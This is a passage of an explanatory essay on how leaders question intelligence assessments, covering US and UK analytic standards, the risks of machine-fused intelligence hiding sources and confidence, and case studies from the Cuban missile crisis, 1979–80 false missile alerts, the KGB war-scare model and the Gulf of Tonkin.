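# AI-fused intelligence and leaders' ability to question its sources, confidence and dissent

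## What does a leader need to question an intelligence assessment?

An intelligence assessment is a judgement about a foreign government, an armed group or an event that analysts form from incomplete and often secret information. Leaders such as presidents, ministers and senior officials use these judgements to decide whether to send troops, warn an ally or wait. They seldom see the underlying information. They get a page or two and perhaps a person to explain it, so their ability to challenge a judgement depends on how much they can learn about how analysts reached it. Machine learning now does some of the sifting and combining that analysts used to do by hand, which may change how much leaders can learn.

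### From raw report to briefing

Two British intelligence bodies commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) from the Alan Turing Institute. The study describes the intelligence process as four functions. Officials set requirements, agencies collect information, analysts assess it, and finished products go to readers. In practice, all four run at once.

Intelligence agencies collect raw reports, such as a case officer's account of what an agent told her, the transcript of an intercepted call, or a satellite photograph. Each gives only a partial view, and any of them may be mistaken or planted. An analyst reads them alongside diplomatic cables and public material, decides which to believe, and writes an all-source assessment, a judgement that weighs every kind of intelligence available on the question.

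The most formal American intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, which Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* calls the most authoritative analytic product of the country's intelligence agencies. Paul Pillar, who oversaw Estimates on the Near East and South Asia, described the process in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Yale Journal of International Affairs). An analyst at one agency may write the first draft. One of about a dozen national intelligence officers then leads a long round of coordination until all the agencies have a text they can approve.

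A leader may get an assessment in a briefing as well as in writing. Robert Blackwill, who handled European and Soviet affairs on the White House's National Security Council staff in 1989–90, told Davis, in *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis*, that briefings could help him more than memos because he could ask questions. He also complained that some of the memos he ordered had passed through too many reviewers, when he wanted the analyst's unvarnished answer. Analysts condense hundreds of reports into a paper, and briefers condense the paper into a few minutes of talk. Leaders couldn't work without this condensing, but it becomes a problem when it removes the facts they need to judge how far to trust the result.

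### One judgement, with and without its supports

A leader can ask what sources a judgement rests on, how probable the event is, how well founded the analysts think their view is, and who disagrees. The following example is invented, but an analyst could write something like it.

> Country A will probably move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons within ten days. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. We rely mainly on an officer in the missile force's supply branch. His earlier reports have proved accurate, but he heard of the order from a colleague and hopes that we will resettle his family. Satellite images from Tuesday show fuel trucks at two of the five garrisons. The defence ministry's analysts disagree with our judgement. They think a move is unlikely and link the trucks to a yearly exercise.

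Here is the same judgement without the sources, the likelihood, the confidence and the dissent.

> Country A is about to move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons.

The short version is easier to read and much more alarming. A leader with the long version can ask whether the colleague has access to such orders, whether the officer would gain by frightening his handlers, and whether fuel trucks turned up at the same two garrisons before last year's exercise. The leader can also see that a new satellite pass over the other three garrisons might settle the matter by tomorrow, which is a reason to wait a day before raising the alert. With the short version, a leader can ask only how the analysts know. Someone can answer only if the missing facts are in an endnote or an analyst's memory.

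Newcomers often confuse likelihood with analytic confidence. Likelihood is how probable analysts think it is that an event will happen or a claim is true. Analytic confidence is how well founded they think that judgement is, given the sources, the reasoning and the gaps. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is one half. A person who knows nothing about an election between two strangers might also give each candidate a one-half chance, but with very little confidence, and a single piece of news could move that estimate to 90 per cent.

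Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the post that sets standards for the country's analysts, makes the same distinction. Under PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or volatile the subject is. They then add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how more work could reduce it. The explanation of how to reduce uncertainty is the most useful part for leaders, because they can then ask for that work.

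### The American and British rules

American analysts work under standards that grew out of the failure to prevent the September 11 attacks and the mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons. Congress responded in 2004 with a reform law. According to the Belfer Center (2024), the law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity, timeliness, political independence, breadth and tradecraft (analysts' working methods) of finished intelligence.

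ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, turned that duty into five standards. Four of them follow the law's wording closely. The fifth contains nine tradecraft standards, under which analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express the uncertainty in major judgements and explain its causes;
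3. separate reported information from assumptions and judgements;
4. examine alternative explanations and outcomes;
5. address what the matter means for the reader;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgement has changed, or why it has not;
8. make accurate judgements, including difficult ones;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The second standard covers both likelihood and confidence. For likelihood, it sets a seven-step scale, with two alternative terms and a percentage range for each step. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, also has seven steps, but the steps on the two scales do not match.

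| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
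| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

On the American scale, "probably" in the specimen still leaves between a one in five and a nearly one in two chance that the missiles stay where they are. An event with a 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the two phrases might lead a cabinet to different decisions. PHIA prefers words to bare numbers because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would suggest more precision than the analysts have.

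ICD 203 has no matching scale for confidence, but it forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The specimen follows this rule. "We have moderate confidence that Country A will probably move its missiles" would break it, and a reader could easily mistake the two hedges for one.

The only sentence on dissent comes at the end of the seventh standard. Analysts should fully consider significant differences of judgement, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to the attention of customers, as the trade calls readers. The wording is "should", whereas the rule on likelihood terms uses "must". An analyst who suspects that someone has distorted a judgement for political reasons can also complain in confidence to an ombuds at ODNI, usually after trying their own agency's procedures, but that complaint does not go to the leader. People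 saw value in showing disagreement before these rules existed. *Truth to Power*, an essay from the Hoover Press, cites the 9/11 Commission's view that Estimates had often highlighted areas of dispute and had sometimes caused controversy for that reason.

A separate ODNI directive on sources, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, gives analysts four ways to document them, including two kinds of citation. The *source reference citation* is a numbered endnote, which analysts must add whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement depends on one. It must give enough detail for a reader with the right access to find the original report, and should point to the most original version available. This makes it easier to catch circular reporting, where one source reaches the analyst by several routes and is counted as several sources. The *appended reference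 citation* is optional and covers background reading.

The *source descriptor* briefly states what bears on a single source's quality: its access, age, record, and possible bias or motive. In the specimen, the clause about the officer who heard the order from a colleague is a source descriptor. The *source summary statement* treats the evidence as a whole. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the source base, the most important sources, and which sources corroborate or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages it but does not require it. It is probably the most valuable of the four for a leader who has five minutes before a meeting and no time to read thirty endnotes.

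ICD 206 also lets analysts send out a paper without full sourcing when a crisis leaves no time to include it, and reissue it with complete sourcing up to 30 days later. Leaders may therefore have to wait for written sourcing during a crisis, when they have most reason to ask about it.

Britain's standards similarly grew out of the official inquiries into the Iraq war. PHIA, which is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, dates from 2005 and heads a profession that the Organisation puts at over 1,700 analysts. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* requires all members of the profession who do all-source work to follow the Common Analytical Standards. PHIA (2025) lists eight: assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

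To make a product auditable, analysts should produce and keep a fully referenced version of it, with notes on the main evidence behind every judgement and on information that contradicts it. A later inquiry can use this version to reconstruct how analysts reached a judgement, but it helps a minister during a briefing only if someone can open it and answer from it. PHIA expects analysts to tell customers about significant differences between departments when the two sides cannot agree, so analysts need not tell the minister about a disagreement that the drafters settle among themselves.

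### When a machine does the combining

Hughes and colleagues define AI-enriched intelligence as intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning or from generative AI such as large language models. This broad category would include an analyst's assessment based on a machine translation of a garrison commander's intercepted call. The evidence would still be one call by one man, and a linguist could check the translation against the recording.

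Machine fusion is a narrower term for using machine learning to combine reports or sensor data from several sources into one output. Suppose a model takes in the supply officer's report, Tuesday's images and a month of radio traffic, and returns a single line, "launchers preparing to move, garrison three, 0.87". The number is a confidence score, which the model attaches to its own output and which may not match how often the model is right. A hurried reader could mistake it for a likelihood or for analytic confidence. The line also doesn't show that the supply officer was passing on hearsay and wants a favour.

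Hughes and colleagues observe that a model's output may combine sources of varying reliability, and that its opacity can make it hard for analysts to understand its limits. This is harder still when one model's output becomes another's input. They also note that AI can enter during collection, before the assessment staff see anything. An analyst may then mistake AI-fused output for a raw report and write an honest source descriptor that omits what a leader would want to know.

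The usual proposed remedy is provenance, a record of the sources and processing steps behind a claim. Engineers call this record data lineage when a computer system writes it automatically as it processes data. Usage varies, and The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI* uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for what happens to them afterwards.

### Does a doubting leader slow a crisis?

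A leader's ability to question intelligence may help limit escalation, the climb from a dispute towards fighting or heavier weapons. Evidence that an opponent is about to attack is often thin. A leader who can see that it is thin may wait, ask for more or choose a milder response. Leaders are less likely to show this restraint if intelligence arrives in a form they cannot question.

In an essay for the CIA's Kent Center, Davis (2003) argues that because leaders answer for the actions they take, they are entitled to test analysts' judgements and the confidence behind them. More recent writers bring in AI. Erskine and Miller describe two ways in which existing systems could enter a state's decision to use force, through automated self-defence and through software that supports human decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that decision-support software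 already analyses intelligence for the American military, that it carries risks of escalation, and that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover it. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), had earlier written a fictional account in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and no one is afterwards sure what caused it. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates the worry that people could still make the decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

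AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a common objection to the escalation claim: political leaders would never surrender a nuclear decision to a machine, or even consult one about it. This may well be true, but the claim can hold anyway, because a leader who would never ask a chatbot for advice can still read an intelligence assessment whose central fact came from a fusion model.

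A harder objection is that a leader who can question intelligence may use a dissent to dismiss a correct warning, or may distrust a reassuring assessment and arm against a threat that does not exist. According to Pillar's account of Iraq, some of the principal policymakers worked to discredit intelligence judgements that did not support the case for war. The ability to question intelligence restrains escalation only when the leader is looking for reasons to hold back, or at least has an open mind.

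Another view is that leaders hardly ever used this kind of detail, so losing it would do little harm. The strongest testimony for this comes from Blackwill, who told Davis that in two years on the National Security Council staff he did not read a single National Intelligence Estimate and knew of only one colleague who did. He spent sixty seconds on the daily intelligence digest, and said there was no penalty for ignoring any of this material. *Intelligence and You* (Katz, 2018), a guide for policymakers, opens with an official who has a big meeting in the morning and has not been reading the intelligence. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) treats neglect, including the habit of picking out analyses that fit existing views, as one of the main problems in the relationship between policymakers and intelligence. The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in a review of his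 *Enemies of Intelligence*, thinks failures occur more often among those who consume intelligence than among those who produce it. Pillar goes further, telling the Yale Journal of International Affairs that in the biggest decisions, such as going to war, leaders' picture of the world has come more from instinct, strategic conviction and national culture than from intelligence.

Blackwill's testimony supports this view less than it seems to. He ignored papers written for a general audience, but he had analysts come to his office to answer his questions, mostly about the domestic politics of European countries. This works only if the analysts know what a judgement is based on. A leader therefore does not need to read the endnotes, as long as someone the leader can ask has read them and can answer.

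Pillar's point is harder to answer, because no source descriptor will change the mind of a leader who decided on war before the assessment arrived. But he is talking about wars and grand strategies that leaders may plan over months or years. A warning of imminent attack is different, because a president cannot know by instinct whether fuel trucks reached a garrison on Tuesday. The record of the Cold War's nuclear crises can show, better than a busy adviser's recollections, whether leaders in that position asked where the warning came from and whether the answer held them back.

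## How did leaders question intelligence in nuclear crises?

President John F. Kennedy secretly taped meetings with his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, so historians can follow his questions to the intelligence briefers almost word for word. The Soviet Union had been shipping troops and weapons to Cuba since the summer of 1962. On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba, and two days later the CIA brought the pictures to the White House in the morning.

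### The briefings of 16 October 1962

The transcript of the first meeting, in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), covers 69 minutes in 35 pages. Questions about the photographs fill roughly the first eight pages, which suggests they took about a quarter of an hour. Arthur Lundahl and Sidney Graybeal, who both knew the evidence at first hand, gave most of the answers. Lundahl ran the CIA's photo-interpretation centre, and Graybeal was its missile specialist.

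Lundahl reported a launch site for medium-range ballistic missiles and at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each about 67 feet long. Kennedy asked how he knew what kind of missile it was. Lundahl replied that he could tell by its length, according to the History News Network. He admitted that his analysts had never seen an installation like this one, even in the Soviet Union.

Graybeal then explained that length alone could not identify the missile. It might fit either of two Soviet missiles that the Americans knew about, partly from photographs of parades in Moscow. One was about 68 feet long and could fly up to 700 miles. The other was 73 feet long and could fly 1,100 miles, far enough to threaten Washington. The reconnaissance photographs did not show whether the crews had taken off a nose cone of four or five feet. If they had, a 67-foot object under canvas could be the longer missile.

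Kennedy then asked whether the missile was ready to fire. Graybeal said no, but he could not say when it would be. That depended on whether the crews had checked the equipment after its sea voyage and surveyed the site. If they had, they could have one missile ready in two to three hours.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked about the nuclear warheads. Graybeal said the interpreters had looked very hard and found no isolated or specially guarded area that might hold them. McNamara thought it inconceivable that the Soviets would leave warheads on open ground without even a fence, and concluded that the missiles were very unlikely to be ready within a day or two. But General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether the site could already be operational apart from the missing fence. When McNamara asked whether a hardened installation outside Havana might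 store warheads, Lundahl said he could not tell from photographs alone.

Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, transcribe a second session that began at 6:30 that evening. This time the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, gave the briefing. He said the missiles probably used solid fuel and had the longer range, mainly because the photographs showed no radar and no oxygen equipment. He was wrong about the fuel, since the missile burned a liquid propellant that needed no oxygen plant. He estimated that all the launchers could be operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. Kennedy noticed a map with a range circle and asked when it was drawn and whether it reflected the new information. Carter said it dated from some time earlier.

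McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was less easily satisfied. He warned that a decision based on a bad guess about the missiles would be catastrophic, and asked how the CIA knew what they were. Carter replied that they matched missiles that analysts had identified and verified in the Soviet Union. Bundy asked what that verification was based on. He acknowledged that everyone had accepted the figures and seen them in charts for years, but said, "I don't know how we know."

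Carter cited American monitoring of Soviet test firings and IRONBARK, the codeword for material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West. He said he would have to bring in the analysts for a fuller account. McNamara then told the group that he had spent part of the day with his own experts trying and failing to prove that these were not medium-range missiles. He still considered their exact range a guess.

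McNamara's advice on military action depended on the answers. In the John F. Kennedy Library's transcript of that morning's policy discussion, he argued that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, because pilots could not be sure of destroying them all before the crews launched one. If he saw a warhead beside a launcher that could fire it, he would strongly oppose an attack. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, doubted that this was the critical point, since a Soviet decision to fire would mean general nuclear war in any case.

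Questioning the intelligence did not turn Kennedy against force that day. In *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, Taylor noted that Kennedy was certain the United States should at least take out all the known missiles. An estimate of when missiles will be ready can also push a leader towards attack by setting a deadline, but this one gave the advisers reason to believe they had some days. Taylor told the evening meeting that the chiefs wanted two or three more days of photography and saw no hurry, and McNamara had already arranged further U-2 flights. By 22 October Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade instead of a strike.

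The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), which drew on flights of 17 October, replaced the two-week estimate with a warning that the missiles in western Cuba "must be considered operational now". By McNamara's test, this weighed against an air strike. He could apply the test only because the analysts had told him on Tuesday what they were unsure of and had kept looking for the answer.

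### What the questions could not reveal

A month earlier, American analysts had judged that the Soviets were unlikely to do this. In the Special National Intelligence Estimate of 19 September, the CIA (1962) and the other agencies accepted that the Soviet Union could gain considerable military advantage from medium-range missiles in Cuba. They thought a submarine base was more likely, but that either step would be out of keeping with Soviet practice and policy. According to *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, part of the cable traffic between CIA headquarters and its director, the main reason was that the risk of American intervention was too great, unless Soviet policy had changed radically.

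A reader could see and challenge this reasoning. The judgement rested mostly on an assumption about Soviet caution, and a sceptical leader could have asked what the analysts would expect to see if that assumption were false. But leaders are unlikely to ask that about a judgement they share. On 16 October, Rusk said that none of them had really believed the Soviets would go so far.

One senior official, CIA director John McCone, had believed it. He was on his honeymoon in France that September, and a CIA collection of documents on the crisis includes the ["honeymoon cables"] he sent from there.

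McCone claimed in *Memorandum for Discussion* (1962) that he had predicted the deployment in at least a dozen reports since early August. He wrote this the day after the White House saw the photographs that showed he had been right, but Rusk's remarks on 16 October partly support his claim. Rusk recalled that McCone had suggested weeks earlier that Khrushchev might want Americans to learn what it was like to live under medium-range missiles.

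McCone reasoned, without any secret source, that the Soviets would hardly install so many anti-aircraft missiles unless they had something valuable to protect. The estimate's conclusions did not record his disagreement, so a reader who relied on them would not have learned that the head of the CIA doubted its main judgement. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimate, defended it by arguing that analysts could not be expected to foresee a decision that was such a bad mistake for the Soviets. This is a fair defence of the analysts' reasoning, but it doesn't explain why readers should not have been told about McCone's.

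Leaders also could not question reports they had not received, and some reports were slow to reach readers. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962) reviewed a requirement that photo-interpreters corroborate reports before the CIA published them, and a later ban on publication.

Even on 16 October, leaders asked good questions about the warheads but got a wrong answer. The warheads had been in Cuba since 4 October. Carter told the evening meeting that a guarded facility at Bejucal was the best candidate for a storage site, although the evidence was totally inadequate. The journalist Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), identified Bejucal as the bunker where Soviet troops kept the missiles' warheads. Analysts had discounted it because it lacked the heavy fencing they expected around nuclear weapons, and McNamara had also reasoned from a missing fence.

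The Americans also badly underestimated the Soviet force. The briefers knew by 23 October, according to Zelikow and May's summary, that only Soviet personnel manned the missile sites, but analysts that month estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Former Soviet officials and Russian records later indicated that there were about 42,000, with nearly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. An American invasion force might have met nuclear fire that none of Kennedy's advisers had planned for, and he could not have learned of this danger by questioning anyone in the Cabinet Room.

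### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Kennedy had days to question the intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis, but a leader warned that missiles are already in the air has only minutes. American warning systems produced several false warnings of this kind in 1979 and 1980.

The missile attack warning system used two kinds of sensor that relied on different physical effects. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, combined the data and sent its analysis to three other command posts, two for the Pentagon and one for the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that the satellites and the main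 radar for submarine-launched missiles also fed all four posts directly. A duty officer could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with the data from those sensors.

When an indication looked doubtful or threatening, the duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. If the danger seemed real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people. Only the third step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater, two senators who investigated the alarms, counted 78 display conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four alarms reached the second step. By the time of their report, none had ever reached the third.

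At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon connected William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to one of these calls. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) reported that one of three west-coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom told Brzezinski the experience was chilling and that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar's high confidence applied only to its own reading and did not help in deciding whether anyone had fired a missile.

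The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much larger. A test scenario of a mass attack got into NORAD's live display, and from there to the other command posts. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the episode to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within sixty seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no attack, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

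Brown concluded that the system had worked, but he was defending a system he was responsible for, and other records are less reassuring. The National Security Archive states at the head of a later collection that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

A better-known story comes from the former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brzezinski told Gates that Odom had woken him at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say other systems showed no launches. Gates's account suggests a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. But the November alarm came mid-morning, Washington time, so Brzezinski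 may have been remembering another night.

One possible example of leaders questioning intelligence comes from 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack as well.

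Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Engineers traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's messages. The chip had been randomly replacing zeros with twos in the missile counts. NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June while looking for the cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained this alarm without a threat assessment conference.

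Before the repairs, NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. Engineers added one, along with software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. The Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Carter could question these events only afterwards. When Brown reported that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks that officials took too much comfort from the outcome. Officers might have reacted more dangerously during a political crisis, or if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers who had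 learned to look for a computer fault might lose time if a real attack followed a burst of false data. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued in 1979 against plans to launch missiles on electronic warning, because the warning systems were not good enough.

### The KGB's computer model

Soviet leaders received a different kind of machine-made warning. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed a secret report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, which the government released in 2015 with parts blacked out. It describes a KGB computer model of the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. The model was meant to warn Soviet leaders if their country became so weak that the United States might be tempted to strike first.

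The Board reported that the model drew on about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. It scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. The specialists who ran it considered 60 the minimum for safety, 70 a comfortable margin, and anything below 40 a sign of dangerous Soviet inferiority. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

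A reader who has only a score of 45 can't tell whether a new American missile, a poor harvest or a change in the weights moved it. The score also contains no evidence that Washington intended to attack, since the United States could be twice as strong as its rival and its president still have no wish for war.

The KGB also asked its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues reported alarming details they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then made Moscow more concerned. A leader could have stopped this by asking the officers in London what they thought, but the officers had good career reasons not to volunteer their doubts.

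Historians disagree about how much any of this influenced Soviet leaders. The dispute centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet forces responded with extra intelligence flights and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened readiness. American analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The Board called such judgements overconfident and thought the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without knowing it. Nate Jones, in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that RYAN was still far from fully working in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

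The Board's account offers better evidence that a model existed and had important readers than that those readers acted on its output. The case is therefore weak evidence that a computer score nearly caused a war, but better evidence that a government can send its leaders an alarming number every month without giving them a way to question it.

### Who could answer, and how quickly

The most useful questions in these cases were how the analysts knew, and what else they should be able to see if they were right. The second question helps only when the sensors would have detected the missing evidence. On 9 November 1979, working satellites would have detected hundreds of rocket launches, so the fact that they detected none was strong evidence of a false alarm. In Cuba, a U-2 could not see inside a bunker, so the lack of visible warheads proved very little.

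Kennedy got his clearest answers from Lundahl and Graybeal, who could tell him what the photographs did not show. Carter outranked both, but he could only partly answer Bundy's question without them. At the command posts, the most important people were duty officers who had access to the original sensor data and could telephone their counterparts.

Kennedy's first questions took about fifteen minutes, McNamara's attempt to disprove the finding took part of a day, and new photographs took another day or two. The officers who dismissed the false warnings had between one and six minutes, and no president took part. When there is so little time, leaders must ask their questions years earlier, when officials decide whether the people on duty will see the original data as well as the combined result.

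## How were doubts lost before the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq decisions?

On 4 August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson had one afternoon to work out whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. He concluded that they had and ordered the bombing of North Vietnam's naval bases, but there had been no attack. President George W. Bush had months to consider whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was building nuclear ones. He ordered an invasion in March 2003, and American inspectors then found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. In both cases, some people inside the intelligence agencies had doubted the evidence. The surviving documents show which of their doubts never reached the president and which reached him without changing his mind.

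### A warning that named no target

The 1964 crisis began on 2 August, when North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats this attack as beyond doubt. The Maddox carried radio operators who were listening to North Vietnamese communications, and South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the coast at the same time under an American plan. Johnson sent the ship back with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and Americans at listening posts watched for signs of another attack.

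The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, oversaw the listening posts. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, NSA historian Robert Hanyok reconstructed the events from 122 intelligence products. The agency's official version had relied on fifteen. He wrote the study for a classified journal in 2001, but the agency did not publish it until 2005. According to a New York Times report quoted by the National Security Archive, senior NSA officials had feared comparisons with the intelligence on Iraq.

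On the afternoon of 4 August, US Marines at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted part of a North Vietnamese naval message. As they understood it, three boats were to prepare for military operations that night. The Marines sent a Critic, the most urgent intelligence alert, warning of possible operations against the destroyers. But the intercepted text included no target or description of the operation, and the Marines had missed the rest of the message. The phrase they translated as "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement. Hanyok concludes that the message was about moving boats damaged two days earlier.

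Analysts at a US Navy station in San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same message and thought it was about refuelling. They sent their report two levels of urgency below a Critic, so it came out only after the destroyers had stopped firing. The agencies' rules on urgency put the alarming interpretation first, without anyone having to suppress the one about refuelling.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the destroyers, thought the Critic described an intercepted plan of attack. He did not know that the Marines had inferred the target. He reported that he had information of an imminent attack, and his crews watched their screens expecting one. A one-line source descriptor, such as "message incomplete; target inferred from the events of 2 August", might have helped him.

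For about two hours that night, the destroyers manoeuvred and the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at radar contacts that vanished after a few sweeps. Sonar operators reported over two dozen torpedoes, but Herrick and his officers later realised that the sonar had picked up turbulence from the ships' own sharp turns. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats.

Just as the shooting began, the Marines at Phu Bai issued a new report. A tug was going to tow away the torpedo boat named in their warning, and they commented that it would apparently take no part in any military operations. The two patrol boats the warning named were helping with the salvage. Hanyok argues that this should have stopped the NSA from reporting an attack. Instead, the agency mentioned the correction at the end of a situation report that evening, Washington time, and suggested that boats from a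 base at Quang Khe had attacked. Hanyok calculated that those boats, which carried no torpedoes, would have needed to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour, 58 per cent above their top speed.

### Two messages become one

Herrick's doubts reached Washington. Within an hour of the action ending, he reported many doubts about it and suggested that aircraft search for wreckage in the morning. He then added that the Maddox had "never positively identified a boat as such". Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, told McNamara, the defence secretary, that there was a little doubt about what had happened. By then Johnson had approved an air strike but wanted confirmation.

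He seemed to get it from an NSA translation that afternoon. It read like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, in which the sailors claimed to have shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Hanyok found that the NSA had joined two messages that San Miguel had reported separately, and that the later one had its own North Vietnamese serial number. San Miguel had also translated the loss as two comrades rather than two ships. Hanyok thinks the line probably referred to sailors hit in the fighting on 2 August.

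The timing did not fit either. The North Vietnamese filed the message about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the supposed battle was still going on. They encrypted by hand and had to relay the information between stations, so someone had probably written the original account before or just as the firing started. The NSA's analysts did not point this out. Readers in Washington received the translation well after the shooting had stopped and took it for a report on a finished battle. The decrypted Vietnamese text, which might explain how "comrades" became "ships" in the translation, is missing from the agency's archives.

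The team handling the intercepts probably had fewer than ten people, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours. Some of the linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier. The team couldn't tell whether the message concerned 2 August or the night of 4 August, and chose 4 August because the time of the intercept matched the battle. Hanyok calls this a coin toss. NSA staff do not seem to have mentioned this doubt when they briefed the Pentagon, so officials received a low-confidence judgement as fact.

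### What Johnson and McNamara saw

McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met before five o'clock to weigh the evidence and settled on five reasons to believe the attack had happened. A searchlight had lit up the Turner Joy, someone had seen the lights of a boat's bridge, a boat had fired at American aircraft, the North Vietnamese had reported losing two boats, and Sharp had decided that the attack was real. The reports of firing at aircraft and of lost boats both came from the faulty NSA translation, so one document counted as two of the five reasons, much as in circular reporting.

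Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean either two boats or two men. He does not seem to have heard the more important doubt, that the analysts were unsure which day the message described. If it described 2 August, it proved nothing about 4 August under either translation.

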